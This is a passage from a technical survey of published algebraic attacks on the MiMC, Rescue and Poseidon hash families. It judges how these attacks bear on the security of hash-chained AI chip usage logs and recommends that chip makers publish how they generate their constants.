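The first equation gives w = 8, and the other two then give x = 9 and z = 5. General-purpose software can compute a Gröbner basis for any system. It normally computes one in an order that suits the algorithm and then converts it to this form.

The size of the task depends on the ideal degree, which is the number of solutions, including those outside the field. The toy has an ideal degree of 9, the same as the degree of its final equation in x. The number of steps needed to convert a basis is roughly the ideal degree raised to a power between 2 and 3. With a trick that lets the attacker skip the first round, the ideal degree for Rescue with cubes, three elements and r rounds is 3^(3(r−1)), or 19,683 for four rounds and 531,441 for five. Bariant and colleagues had seen this pattern in experiments. In 2024, Yang, Zheng and colleagues proved in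 *A New Security Evaluation Method Based on Resultant for Arithmetic-Oriented Algorithms* that the degree of the final equation can't be higher than this.

Resultants work poorly on most large systems, because each elimination multiplies the degrees and adds false solutions. They work better on a hash because the unknowns from the last round appear in very few equations, so the attacker can eliminate them first and work backward. Yang and colleagues also replaced every cube as soon as it appeared, as in the toy example. This keeps the degree in nearly every remaining unknown below three, so most eliminations need only the determinant of a 5-by-5 matrix.

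Interpolation, which MiMC's designers considered as a way to reconstruct the cipher, also helps to compute resultants. Yang and colleagues replaced one unknown with numbers, computed the resultant for each number in parallel, and reconstructed the final polynomial from the results. The toy's final polynomial is a cubic in x³, so four values determine all its coefficients. Setting x³ to 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 10, 7, 5 and 0.

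An attacker has much less to exploit in Keccak. An algebraic attack on the 18-round version of Rescue has 51 unknowns once the first round is removed. The same approach to Keccak would need an unknown bit for most of its 38,400 AND operations.

### What a CICO solution gives a forger

Bariant, Boeuf and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Resultant Attack against Arithmetization-Oriented Primitives*, point out that solving CICO-1 gives a collision in a sponge whose capacity is one element. Suppose a forger finds two first blocks that both leave the capacity at zero. The sponge adds the next block to the rest of the state, so the forger can choose next blocks that make the two states identical. The two messages then have the same digest, as long as any later blocks match. The method also works if the capacity starts at a constant other than zero.

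Such a collision is still far from enough to falsify a log. The forger needs an input that contains the true previous digest, the right chip identifier and the next sequence number, but a solver returns field elements that look random. In the 352-bit record used earlier, the forger can vary only the 96-bit count and the 128-bit random value. That allows 2²²⁴ records, so the chance that a false one has the same 255-bit digest as the true record is about one in 2³¹.

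But the proof's circuit has to enforce those lengths. At width 5, the random value can have a field element to itself. If the circuit accepts any number there, the forger can keep the true previous digest, identifier and sequence number, enter a false count, and solve for a random value that produces the record's true digest. This problem is much like CICO-1 and has about one solution for every false count. The trick that skips the first round needs freedom over several inputs, so the forger couldn't use it, and the attack would take more work than the published figures. Checking that the random value has at most 128 bits takes about 128 constraints per record and removes nearly all of these solutions.

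The number of fixed elements depends on the field. In a 255-bit field, the capacity and the digest are one element each, so the relevant problem is CICO-1. In a 31-bit field, both have eight elements, so a forger would have to solve something closer to CICO-8. Solving CICO-1 there takes only about 2³¹ guesses, or a few seconds' work, and poses no threat. Each extra fixed element adds an equation that the solution has to satisfy. Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2025) wrote that progress had mainly been limited to a single constrained output, and extended one of the Gröbner-basis methods beyond it. A break of CICO-1 in a large field is therefore little guide to the security of the same design in a small one.

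### MiMC over binary fields

The best-known attack on MiMC works only over binary fields. In 2020, Eichlseder, Grassi and colleagues showed how to recover the full cipher's secret key with less work than trying every key (*An Algebraic Attack on Ciphers with Low-Degree Round Functions*). Li and Preneel had earlier attacked 38 rounds of a low-memory variant.

The 2020 attack uses the degree in individual bits. Squaring in a binary field is linear, because (a + b)² = a² + b², so a cube is only quadratic when written out in bits. MiMC's designers expected repeated cubing to push this degree close to its maximum well before the last round. Eichlseder and colleagues showed that it grows by at most about 1.58 a round, so it approaches the maximum only at the very end.

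They exploited this with a kind of repeated differencing. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 have differences 3, 5 and 7, then 2 and 2, and then 0, because the third differences of a quadratic are always zero. Similarly, XORing a function's outputs over a large enough set of inputs gives zero if its degree in bits is low. For 129-bit MiMC, this works for up to 80 of the 82 rounds. The attacker then writes the zero sum as a polynomial in the unknown key and finds its roots.

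| Block size | Rounds | Work to recover the key | Chosen ciphertexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 bits | 82 | About 2¹²³ encryptions | 2¹²⁸ |
| 255 bits | 161 | About 2²⁴⁷ encryptions | 2²⁵⁴ |

Eichlseder and colleagues calculated that five more rounds would restore the security of the 129-bit version against this attack. Bouvier, Canteaut and Perrin later studied in more detail how the degree grows, in *On the Algebraic Degree of Iterated Power Functions* (2022).

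None of this would help someone forge a usage log, because the attack requires decrypting half of all possible ciphertexts under one secret key. In a log where the record serves as the key, each record encrypts only one value. The attack doesn't work at all over a prime field, because it needs a set of inputs that is closed under addition, or a shifted copy of such a set. In the integers modulo a prime, the only such sets are single elements and the entire field.

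### MiMC over prime fields

An earlier attack on the Feistel version used general properties of the Feistel structure and did not rely on the cube. The root-finding attack described above is more relevant to hashing. In November 2021, the Ethereum Foundation offered bounties for practical attacks on shortened versions of four hashes, including Feistel-MiMC over a 64-bit field. Bariant and colleagues solved many of the MiMC challenges, including one the Foundation had considered hard. For 22 rounds, the Foundation had claimed a security level of 2⁶⁸, but Bariant and colleagues estimated their attack's complexity at 2⁴⁷. The Foundation then replaced the challenges with versions of 22 to 40 rounds. By the designers' formula, full Feistel-MiMC over that field would have 82 rounds.

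These results confirmed the designers' view of how the degree grows. MiMC's original description gave an estimated complexity of about 2⁶⁹ for interpolation on 22 rounds, but only 2²¹ for key recovery using greatest common divisors. The challenges had too few rounds for the security the Foundation claimed.

Gröbner bases don't help much against MiMC either. Eichlseder and colleagues recount that other cryptanalysts gave every round its own unknown and found that the resulting equations already form a Gröbner basis. The attacker can therefore skip the first step, computing the basis, but the final equation still has degree about 3^r for r rounds of x³. With 91 rounds of x⁷ in a 255-bit field, the degree is around 2²⁵⁵. An attacker limited to less than 2¹²⁸ work could find roots for fewer than half of those rounds.

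MiMC has a large margin against this attack when used as a hash, even though its designers added no rounds for safety. They chose the number of rounds to protect a 255-bit key, and a log's hash only needs 128-bit security. MiMC is also absent from Perrin's list of broken hashes, but this is only weak evidence of its security, because the list also omits Rescue and cryptanalysts had broken one version of Rescue by then.

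### Rescue's security argument

Rescue's designers expected its roots to force attackers to use Gröbner bases. They estimated how many rounds would make the best such attack take 2¹²⁸ steps, then multiplied that number by 1.5. For a version that uses cubes and a state of three elements, the estimate is 12 rounds, which becomes 18. The estimate was for general algorithms, but resultants exploit the structure of Rescue's equations.

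Practical attacks on Rescue-Prime, the 2020 specification of the hash, have become much faster as a result. The table gives times for solving CICO-1 on a version that uses cubing and a state of three elements.

| Attack | Method | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bariant and colleagues, 2022 | Gröbner basis | 3 days | About 2⁵⁷ steps (estimate) | |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Resultants | 15 minutes | About a day | About 2⁶⁰ steps (estimate) |
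| Bariant and colleagues, 2025 | Faster resultants | 2.4 seconds | 6 minutes | 2 days 4 hours |

The Ethereum Foundation had rated the five-round challenge hard. The improvement in 2025 is larger than the difference in running times, because Yang and colleagues used 32 processor threads and Bariant and colleagues used one, though on a machine with a terabyte of memory. Six rounds are only a third of the full 18, and each additional round multiplies the ideal degree by 27.

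The estimates for full versions are more worrying to a designer. Bariant and colleagues estimated that attacking 12 rounds would take 2⁹³ steps, when it should have taken 2¹²⁸. At 18 rounds their attack would take 2¹³⁷ steps, so the 128-bit version remained secure against it, but with a much smaller margin than its designers intended. The 256-bit version had almost no margin left, at 2²⁵⁷ steps. The attack would break the 512-bit version, which has 66 rounds, in an estimated 2⁴⁷⁵ steps, the first break of any full version of Rescue.

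### The June 2026 attack

In *Resultants Meet Resultant*, Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2026) report breaking versions of Rescue with claimed security of 128 and 256 bits, again for CICO-1. Earlier attacks began with one unknown at the input and added another for every root. Bak and colleagues start with two unknowns in the middle of the permutation. They eliminate the temporary unknowns in a similar way, which leaves two equations in two unknowns. They then use a fast algorithm for resultants to combine these equations.

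The change removes a factor that grew with each additional root. The previous attack took about D · (2 − 1/α)ⁿ operations, before logarithmic factors, where D is the ideal degree, α the power and n the number of roots. The new one takes about D^1.2 to D^1.25, depending on how fast large matrices can be multiplied. In theory the number of operations could fall almost to D, but nobody has yet found an efficient way to program the algorithms this requires.

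The table applies the new formula to the three versions from the 2025 paper, all of which use cubes and three elements. The last column is a rough estimate because it leaves out logarithmic factors and assumes the same ideal degree as in the earlier attack.

| Claimed security | Rounds | 2025 attack | Ideal degree | Main term of the 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 18 | 2¹³⁷ | 2⁸¹ | 2⁹⁷ to 2¹⁰¹ |
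| 256 bits | 35 | 2²⁵⁷ | 2¹⁶² | 2¹⁹⁴ to 2²⁰² |
| 512 bits | 66 | 2⁴⁷⁵ | 2³⁰⁹ | 2³⁷¹ to 2³⁸⁶ |

The omitted factors can be large. In the 2025 attack on 18 rounds, the main term is 2¹¹⁸ and the full estimate is 2¹³⁷. Even with a similar correction, the estimate for the new attack on the 128-bit version would stay below 2¹²⁸, which is consistent with the break that Bak and colleagues report.

A log over a 255-bit field would use different versions of Rescue, with fifth powers and either 16 rounds at width 3 or 10 rounds at width 5. Both have an ideal degree of 5⁴⁵, or about 2¹⁰⁴, and the main term of the new attack's complexity is between 2¹²⁵ and 2¹³¹. The logarithmic factors would probably raise the total above 2¹²⁸. On this estimate the attack doesn't quite break these versions, but designers could no longer rely on much of Rescue's 50% margin.

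Versions of Rescue-Prime over a 64-bit field are at less risk. In that field, a 256-bit capacity takes up four elements, so a forger would have to solve a problem like CICO-4. Bak and colleagues have an attack on CICO-2, but the computation it needs depends on αⁿ · D instead of D. For Rescue, this roughly squares the ideal degree, and the exponent is also slightly higher.

Nobody today could carry out even the successful attack on 18 rounds, because its final polynomial would have about 2⁸¹ coefficients, and storing them at 16 bytes each would take more than ten trillion terabytes. But estimates of the work an attack needs are falling quickly, which is a concern because a verifier may want to rely on a signed chain head for many years.

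### Setting the number of rounds by the ideal degree

Bariant and colleagues advise designers to stop relying on the difficulty of computing Gröbner bases and to assume that an attack's complexity could be as low as the ideal degree. In *BenX*, Campa, De Cnudde and colleagues (2026) follow this approach for a new hash, basing its security on the dimension of the quotient ring, which is another term for the ideal degree. For small fields, they also choose the number of output elements with algebraic attacks in mind.

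Rescue would need more rounds under this rule. With cubes and three elements, the ideal degree first exceeds 2¹²⁸ at 28 rounds, compared with the current 18. With fifth powers, it passes that threshold at 20 rounds for width 3 and 13 for width 5. The width 5 version would need 390 constraints per record instead of 300, still less than a hundredth of SHA-256's total in a prime field. A log's designer could easily accept this increase, but the result would no longer be standard Rescue, and existing proof libraries would need matching changes.

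The same methods have weakened Anemoi and Griffin more. These are two newer hashes that use fewer roots per round. In 2024 Yang and colleagues estimated that attacking a full version of Anemoi that claimed 127 bits of security would take 2¹¹⁰ steps. A year later Bariant and colleagues lowered the estimate for 128-bit Anemoi to about 2⁸⁰. They also estimated 2⁵⁵ steps for some full versions of Griffin and solved eight of its ten rounds in practice. Bak and colleagues have since broken full versions of both hashes for CICO-2.

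## What attacks have done to Poseidon and Poseidon2

Attacks on Poseidon have accumulated quickly since November 2024, when the Ethereum Foundation began paying for them. In its launch notice, the Foundation offered a total of $500,000 in bounties for breaking versions with fewer rounds, awards for papers on theoretical attacks, and grants for filling gaps in the existing analysis. By May 2026 the budget had passed $1.5 million, according to *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026). Khovratovich co-designed Poseidon and helps run the programme, but the hash's designers do not help decide grants and bounties.

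### The first bounties

The Foundation set challenges in four fields. In the table, 6+8 means six full rounds and eight partial ones.

| Field | Hash and width | S-box | Problem | Solved | Unsolved at close | Usual full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS12-381, 255 bits | Poseidon, 3 | x⁵ | CICO-1 | 6+8, 6+9 | 6+11, 6+16 | 8+57 |
| Goldilocks, 64 bits | Poseidon2, 8 | x⁷ | CICO-1 | 6+7, 6+8, 6+10 | 6+13 | 8+22 |
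| Modulo 2³¹ − 1 | Poseidon2, 16 | x⁵ | CICO-2 | 4+0, 4+1, 6+1, 6+4 | | 8+14 |
| KoalaBear, 31 bits | Poseidon2, 16 | x³ | CICO-2 | 4+1, 4+3, 6+4 | | 8+20 |

Resultants solved most of the challenges in the two small fields. CICO-2 gives two equations in two unknowns, and Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2025), in *Solving CICO-2 bounty instances of Poseidon*, eliminated one of the unknowns by interpolation. They first skipped a round, which left two equations of degree

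d^(R_F − 1 + R_P)

where d is the power in the S-box, R_F the number of full rounds and R_P the number of partial rounds. One would expect the resultant's degree to be the square of this. In experiments it was only

d^(2(R_F − 1) + R_P)

so a full round multiplies the degree by d² and a partial round only by d. Bak and colleagues could not explain the pattern, but took it as a hint that partial rounds give less protection against algebraic attacks than full rounds do.

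For KoalaBear with 6+4 rounds, the resultant has degree 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million. Finding the solution took 2.6 hours and 10 TB of memory, most of it on solid-state drives. For the full 8+20 rounds, the degree would be 3³⁴, and Bak and colleagues estimate the work at about 2¹⁰⁵ steps. Guessing solves CICO-2 in that field in about 2⁶² tries, so the attack doesn't help against the full version.

The Foundation had published an estimate of the difficulty of each challenge. The estimates missed in both directions.

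| Field and rounds | Foundation's estimate | Bak and colleagues' estimate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoalaBear, 4+3 | 2⁴¹ | 2³¹ | 1.55 seconds |
| KoalaBear, 6+4 | 2⁴⁵ | 2⁴³ | 2.6 hours |
| Modulo 2³¹ − 1, 4+0 | 2³⁷ | 2¹⁹ | 0.31 seconds |
| Modulo 2³¹ − 1, 6+1 | 2⁴⁵ | 2³⁷·⁵ | 40 hours |
| BLS12-381, 6+9 | 2³⁶ | 2⁴⁶ | 8.5 days |

Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2026) report in *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances* that the Foundation confirmed all of these solutions. Another team had solved the 6+8-round BLS12-381 challenge before them.

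When the programme closed on 1 December 2025, three challenges worth $40,000 remained unsolved. For BLS12-381, this is largely because the attack needs so much memory. With 6+9 rounds, the attacker's equation has degree 5¹⁴, about six billion, and its coefficients take up 195 GB before any calculation begins. They would take up nearly 5 TB with 6+11 rounds and about 15,000 TB with 6+16.

### Root finding with the Graeffe transform

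The three solved Goldilocks challenges were broken in April and May 2025. That May, two teams independently published a faster way to find the roots of very long polynomials. Sanso and Vitto (2025) described it in *Attacking Poseidon via Graeffe-Based Root-Finding over NTT-Friendly Fields*, and Zhao and Ding (2025) in *Breaking Poseidon Challenges with Graeffe Transforms*. The two teams later merged their work.

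The Graeffe transform turns a polynomial into another of the same degree whose roots are the squares of the original roots. If P(z) = e(z²) + z · o(z²), where e holds the coefficients of the even powers of z and o holds those of the odd powers, the new polynomial is e(z)² − z · o(z)².

An example modulo 17 is P(z) = z² + 8z + 1, which has the roots 3 and 6. Here e(z) = z + 1 and o(z) = 8, so the transform is (z + 1)² − 64z = z² + 6z + 1. Its roots are 9 and 2, the squares of 3 and 6. A second transform gives z² + 1, whose roots are the fourth powers, 13 and 4.

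Repeated squaring shrinks the list of candidates. For example, every nonzero x modulo 17 satisfies x¹⁶ = 1, so its fourth power y = x⁴ satisfies y⁴ = 1. Only 1, 4, 13 and 16 do, so after squaring twice the attacker has to test four values instead of sixteen. For a large field, *Breaking Poseidon with Graeffe* (Sanso, 2025) recommends squaring until the number of candidates is between two and four times the polynomial's degree. A fast transform can then test them all together.

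The attacker still has to recover the root 3 from its fourth power, 13, which is also the fourth power of 5, 12 and 14. The tangent Graeffe method, a variant, does this by shifting every root by a tiny amount at the start. The distance each power has moved by the end identifies the root it came from.

The method relies on fast transforms, so it needs a field in which p − 1 is divisible by a high power of two. BLS12-381 and Goldilocks both qualify, because p − 1 is a multiple of 2³² in each. Designers of proof systems favour such fields because provers use fast transforms too.

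Zhao and Ding measured a speed-up of about 8,000-fold (2¹³) and a 22-fold reduction in memory. The memory saving mattered more. Two extra rounds of x⁵ make the polynomial 25 times as long, so the memory saving lets the attack cover about two more rounds, while the speed-up alone would allow more than five. Zhao and Ding also proved that data movement in such a transform grows roughly as the 4/3 power of its length. A polynomial ten times as long therefore requires over twenty times as much data movement, whereas the usual estimates assume a little more than ten. They conclude that the security margin against root finding is larger in practice than the usual estimates suggest.

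### Round skipping in Poseidon2

Bak and colleagues had skipped one round before solving anything. *Round skips for Poseidon* (Rodríguez García, 2026) explains how this works for a version that multiplies by the matrix before the first S-boxes. The attacker picks a family of inputs that depends on one unknown, x, so that the elements reaching the first S-boxes are, say, x + 4, 2(x + 4) and 5. The S-boxes cube these modulo 101, giving (x + 4)³, 8(x + 4)³ and 24. If the attacker writes y for (x + 4)³, the state is (y, 8y, 24), which has degree one in y, so the first round has not raised the degree. After solving for y, the attacker takes a cube root to get x.

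With an MDS matrix it is hard to do this again in the next round, because by then y has spread to nearly every element. Poseidon2's matrix for full rounds spreads changes less. At width 16 it divides the state into four groups of four, multiplies each group by a small matrix M, and adds the sum of the four results to each of them. If the attacker adds X to the second group and subtracts X from the third, the sum stays the same, so the first and fourth groups don't change.

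The S-boxes can preserve this pattern. Before they act, the second group equals MX plus some constants, and the third equals −MX plus other constants. If the attacker chooses the rest of the input so that the two sets of constants are also opposite, the groups are negatives of each other. They remain so after the S-boxes apply an odd power, because (−a)⁵ = −a⁵. The groups leave the round as Y and −Y, the same pattern as at the start, so the attacker can repeat the process.

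Each round skipped in this way uses four of the attacker's free choices, one for each element in a group. Rodríguez García works through the largest challenge modulo 2³¹ − 1, which has width 16 and 6+4 rounds. CICO-2 fixes two of the sixteen inputs and four more serve as unknowns, which leaves ten for the attacker to choose. Skipping two rounds uses eight of the ten. The conditions are nonlinear, so a solution may not exist for every choice.

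The attack in *Skipping Class* (Merz and Rodríguez García, 2026), published in February, takes 2¹⁰⁶ times less work than the previous best algebraic collision attack on one recommended version with 128-bit security. According to the forum post *Poseidon2b is secure!*, that version uses Poseidon2b, the binary-field variant, in a sponge of width 24 with 15 partial rounds and 32-bit field elements. The claimed security level still stands because earlier algebraic attacks on that version were so slow. If the new attack takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps, the previous one must have taken at least 2²³⁴.

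The paper's main method applies to widths 12, 16, 20 and 24, so it matters for logs that use KoalaBear and other small fields. It does not apply to width 4, which Aztec uses with a 254-bit field. The anonymous developer in the forum post uses Poseidon2b at width 4 over a 128-bit field. The developer applied another of the paper's attacks to that version and projected that it would take 2⁴¹⁰ steps.

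Merz and Rodríguez García also found that a preimage of Poseidon2 can be easier to find than a CICO solution. This undermines the usual practice of treating a version of these hashes as safe if it resists CICO attacks. *Poseidon and Neptune* (Grassi, Koschatko and Rechberger, 2025) had reported the same for Neptune, a relative of Poseidon, in compression mode. A designer who puts twenty inputs into one width-24 call, without a capacity, should therefore look for an analysis of that mode.

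Merz and Rodríguez García say the weakness can be fixed without making Poseidon2 slower, but the Foundation's programme chose to return to the original Poseidon instead. According to Ivezic, Buterin had already cited the programme's findings in February as a reason to keep Poseidon out of Ethereum's built-in functions, because Poseidon2 would either need more rounds or have to be replaced by the original.

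### Why an MDS matrix rules out four-round skips

Khovratovich gives a bound on how far this kind of skipping can go. It uses the branch number b, the smallest possible total of changed inputs and changed outputs for any change to the matrix's input. In a state of t elements, skipping an even number m of full rounds requires

b ≤ 4t / m

and skipping an odd number requires

b ≤ (4t − 2) / (m − 1)

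An MDS matrix has b = t + 1, the largest possible value. A four-round skip would need b ≤ t, so none exists at any width.

Poseidon2's matrix at width 16 has a much smaller branch number, b, than an MDS matrix. Adding x to one element of the second group and subtracting it from the matching element of the third changes two inputs and at most eight outputs, where an MDS matrix would change at least 15 outputs. Poseidon2's b is therefore at most 10, so the bound allows skips of four or even six rounds, though it doesn't show that they exist.

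Rodríguez García offers an informal argument for why full mixing helps, but calls it incomplete. Suppose ℓ of the t elements depend on the unknown after one skipped round. Arranging this uses ℓ − 1 free choices, and the unknown uses another. In the next round the unknown reaches at least t − ℓ + 1 elements, and arranging them to skip a second round uses t − ℓ more choices. Skipping both rounds therefore takes t free choices, but an attacker on CICO-1 has at most t − 1.

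For three-round skips (m = 3), the bound is b ≤ 2t − 1, which an MDS matrix satisfies at every width above one. Nobody had found such a skip by May 2026, and the Foundation was funding a group at ETH Zurich to prove or disprove that one exists.

Rodríguez García also recommends multiplying by the matrix once before the first round, as Poseidon2 does. The original Poseidon starts with the S-boxes, so an input fixed at zero comes out of its S-box as a known constant. The attacker can treat the outputs of the other S-boxes as the unknowns, so the first round of S-boxes offers no protection.

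### The partial collision of April 2026

The Foundation's collision prize was for the original Poseidon at width 16 over KoalaBear, with a cubing S-box and all 8 full and 20 partial rounds. Entrants had to find two inputs whose outputs agreed in q elements. Someone claimed the prize for q = 3 on 6 April 2026.

The result was for the full version of the hash, but it isn't evidence of a weakness. Three KoalaBear elements hold about 93 bits, so ordinary collision search succeeds after about 2⁴⁶·⁵ calls, or 10¹⁴. A machine computing 100 million permutations a second would need under two weeks. Khovratovich's account gives no method for the claim, but ordinary collision search would have been enough.

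| Matching elements | Prize | Calls for a generic search | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $32,000 | 2⁴⁶·⁵ | Claimed |
| 4 | $64,000 | 2⁶² | Open |
| 5 | $128,000 | 2⁷⁷·⁵ | Open |
| 6 | $256,000 | 2⁹³ | Open |
| 7 | $512,000 | 2¹⁰⁸·⁵ | Open |

Each extra element makes the generic search about 46,000 times as long. A search on four elements would have taken a thousand such machines about a year and a half, and one on a log's eight-element digest would need 2¹²⁴ calls. The prize was to run until 2029, but the Foundation paused it on 1 August 2026, shortly before it announced its move to standard hashes.

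The 2026 programme also set CICO problems on the same permutation with six full rounds. Cryptanalysts claimed the version with six partial rounds on 10 April and submitted a solution for eight partial rounds on 6 May. According to Ivezic, the Foundation verified another CICO solution in July.

In another challenge, the zero test, entrants had to find a polynomial that is always zero on the hash's outputs. Such a polynomial doesn't yield a collision, but it would almost never exist for a random function. Ivezic reports that the record rose from 6+7 rounds in early June to 12 partial rounds by 27 July.

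### Degree annihilation

Skipping a round removes it from the attacker's equations. In *Top Gun* (June 2026), Sanso and Vitto described a technique they call degree annihilation, which keeps the round but cancels its highest-degree terms.

Suppose the input to a partial round's S-box is 3(x + 1)³ + 4y³ modulo 11, where x and y are unknowns. If the attacker sets y = 7x, then y³ = 343x³ = 2x³, and the cubic terms add up to 3x³ + 8x³ = 11x³ = 0. This leaves 9x² + 9x + 3. The S-box cubes it, which gives degree 6 instead of 9, and later rounds multiply this lower degree.

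The cancellation uses up an unknown, but wide states have more than enough. At width 16, CICO-2 leaves fourteen free inputs and needs only two unknowns. Sanso and Vitto extend the method to several consecutive partial rounds. Each round has its own equation, and they solve these equations with resultants or Gröbner bases.

The attacker's gain depends on how many later S-boxes inherit the lower degree. In a favourable case, the gain is the same as from skipping one more layer of S-boxes. Sanso and Vitto used the method for new CICO-2 attacks on shortened versions of Poseidon and wrote that the recommended versions remained intact.

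A month later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentioned, without giving details, that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had also improved an attack on Poseidon by less than a factor of ten. Fewer than one and a half additional rounds of x⁵ would offset a tenfold improvement.

### Subspace restriction

The partial rounds have their own weakness, because only one element passes through an S-box. If the attacker's family of inputs keeps that element constant, the round doesn't raise the degree. The attacker must impose one linear condition on the inputs for each partial round neutralised this way.

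Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Linear Subspace Trails in Poseidon*, worked out how many conditions an attacker can afford. In a state of t elements, linear conditions can cover at most t − 1 partial rounds in a row, provided that the matrix has no special structure. For a preimage attack on a sponge, the number of conditions available is

r − min(c, d)

where r, c and d are the numbers of elements in the rate, the capacity and the digest. In August, Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Linear Subspace Trails*, showed that nonlinear conditions can cover up to twice as many rounds. The table applies both results to the versions that a usage log might use.

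| Version | Partial rounds | Covered by linear conditions | Covered by nonlinear conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255-bit field, width 3 | 57 | 1 | 2 |
| 255-bit field, width 5 | 60 | 3 | 6 |
| KoalaBear, width 16 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| KoalaBear, width 24 | 23 | 8 | 16 |

Li and colleagues report an attack that reaches or exceeds the designers' recommended number of partial rounds for several versions of Poseidon, Poseidon2 and Neptune. Taken at face value, this is the most worrying result on honestly generated versions. But it depends on a model of how much work computing a Gröbner basis takes, and such models have been unreliable.

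In *How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction*, Bhati, Tariq and Ashur (2026) combined conditions on full and partial rounds. Their basic method neutralises one initial full round and t − 2k partial rounds for CICO-k, regardless of the matrix and round constants. They posted the paper in August and expanded it in October. Ashur also co-designed Rescue.

They tested it on KoalaBear at width 24, where the full version has 31 rounds (four full, 23 partial, then four full).

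| Initial full rounds | Partial rounds | Final full rounds | Total | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 4 | 28 | CICO-1 |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 25 | CICO-2 |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | 20 | CICO-1 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 | CICO-2 |

The attack on 28 of Poseidon's 31 rounds covers 143 of the 215 S-boxes, about two thirds. The three rounds it omits are all full rounds at the start, where every element passes through an S-box, so counting rounds makes Poseidon look closer to being broken than it is. The 20-round attack covers more S-boxes, 158.

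The basic method fails with two initial full rounds because the attacker runs out of free choices. Bhati and colleagues get past the second round by starting from a state in the middle and computing backward. They choose that state so that several inverse S-boxes, which have a very high degree, cancel each other out. This leaves fewer conditions for the partial rounds, so the attack covers 14 partial rounds instead of 23.

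These attacks solve CICO-1 and CICO-2, but forging a log in a 31-bit field would require solving something closer to CICO-8. For CICO-8, the basic method covers eight partial rounds at width 24 and none at width 16, the same numbers as Li and Wang's linear conditions.

### Collisions from a chosen matrix

Two papers from August 2026 describe attacks that break all 28 rounds (8 full and 20 partial) of Poseidon over the KoalaBear field, at width 16 and with the S-box x³. Both attacks require a mixing matrix designed to make them work.

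In *Slipway*, Vitto (2026) constructed the matrix together with a family of inputs whose first two elements are zero. With that matrix, the four initial full rounds amount to a change of variable, and the next fourteen partial rounds add no degree. The final polynomials therefore have degree 3¹⁰ (59,049) instead of the 3²⁸ (about 23 trillion) that ordinary growth would have given. Vitto solved them to obtain a CICO-2 solution for the full permutation.

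In *Midpoint Reset*, Jo (2026) found a full collision, meaning two inputs whose sixteen output elements all agree in compression mode. The method follows two computations at once and tracks their midpoint and half the difference between them. Modulo 101, two elements with the values 37 and 23 have the midpoint 30 and a half-difference of 7. If the next round constant is 71, adding it makes the midpoint 30 + 71 = 0, and the elements become 7 and −7. Their cubes are 40 and −40, so the midpoint is still zero after cubing.

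Jo requires the matrix to bring the midpoint back to the right value every two rounds by sending one particular state to a state that cancels the next round constants. Two further requirements, the same in every block, keep the difference between the computations in a simple form. The feed-forward cancels the remaining difference at the end.

The attack works only if someone chooses the matrix after fixing the round constants. A random matrix would have practically no chance of meeting the attack's requirements, because mapping even one state to a prescribed output means matching sixteen 31-bit elements, which has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹⁶.

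Yet both matrices are MDS and pass the checks that Poseidon's designers prescribe. Those checks examine only the matrix, so they miss a weakness that depends on the matrix and the constants together. Jo also found a family of such collisions, so a reviewer could not rule them out with a list of bad matrices.

The company that chooses the matrix may be the one the usage log is meant to constrain, because some AI developers design their own accelerators. A chip company could also plant a weak matrix for a favoured customer or under government pressure. The colliding inputs would not automatically be valid records, but whoever built the matrix could try to make them valid.

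The chip maker should therefore publish all the constants and how it generated them. That means the field, the width, the S-box, the numbers of rounds, the generator and its seed, the order in which it drew the constants and the matrix, and any candidates it rejected. A reviewer can then run the generator and compare the results. The designers' own generator takes its seed from the parameters of the hash, which leaves the maker almost nothing to choose. A maker free to pick the seed could try many and keep the one it liked best.

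The constants stored in the chip may also differ from the published ones. Zellic's *Verification of Poseidon constants*, part of a security audit, describes a circuit that rearranges the partial rounds to save work and therefore stores constants derived from the originals. If a chip did the same, its maker would also have to publish the derivation so that a reviewer could trace each stored constant back to the generator.

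Standard parameters make this review much easier. In *EIP-5988*, a discussion of adding Poseidon to Ethereum, Perrin points out that cryptanalysts are used to studying a few fixed functions, such as the three versions of the cipher AES. Poseidon comes in many fields and widths, and each combination has its own constants, matrix and number of rounds. A maker who picks an unusual combination gets little benefit from the attacks others have tried.

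### The recommended versions and the unsettled estimates

The recommended versions of Poseidon in 255-bit fields have a comfortable security margin against the attacks published so far. A forger faces a problem like CICO-1, which requires finding a root of a single high-degree polynomial. At width 5, an attacker who skips one full round and six partial rounds still has 61 rounds of x⁵ left, so the polynomial has degree 5⁶¹, or about 2¹⁴². If degree annihilation removed one more layer, the degree would be about 2¹³⁹. Either way, writing the polynomial down would take more than 2¹²⁸ steps. This is a rough estimate, but it relies on little more than the growth of the degree.

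Security over small fields is harder to judge because a forger there has to solve about eight equations in eight unknowns, and estimates of the work depend on how Gröbner bases behave. Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm "Poseidon"* reports on a study of this question by a Norwegian research institute with French partners. The study found no sign of weakness to algebraic attacks in the parameters most relevant to practice, but other parameters could be weaker than earlier work had predicted. Grassi, Koschatko and Rechberger confirmed the overall security of Poseidon and Poseidon2 against the attacks they studied, but found errors in the original analysis, which set the number of rounds too high in some cases and too low in others.

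Bhati and colleagues show that two estimates for the same function can differ widely. For CICO-1 on a version with three initial full rounds, ten partial rounds and three final full rounds, the standard formulas gave about 2⁵⁶⁰ operations to compute a Gröbner basis and 2⁴⁰⁴ to convert it into a usable form. Restricting the inputs lowered these estimates to 2¹²¹ and 2⁷¹. For a smaller version with three full and eight partial rounds, also infeasible according to the standard formulas, the researchers computed the basis in under five minutes on a server with 96 threads.

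Estimates of an attack's running time can also be too low. Zhao and Ding's result on data movement implies that an attack with very long polynomials takes longer than its arithmetic alone would. The formulas for the time to compute Gröbner bases mostly leave out data movement too, although linear algebra, the slowest step there, uses memory differently.

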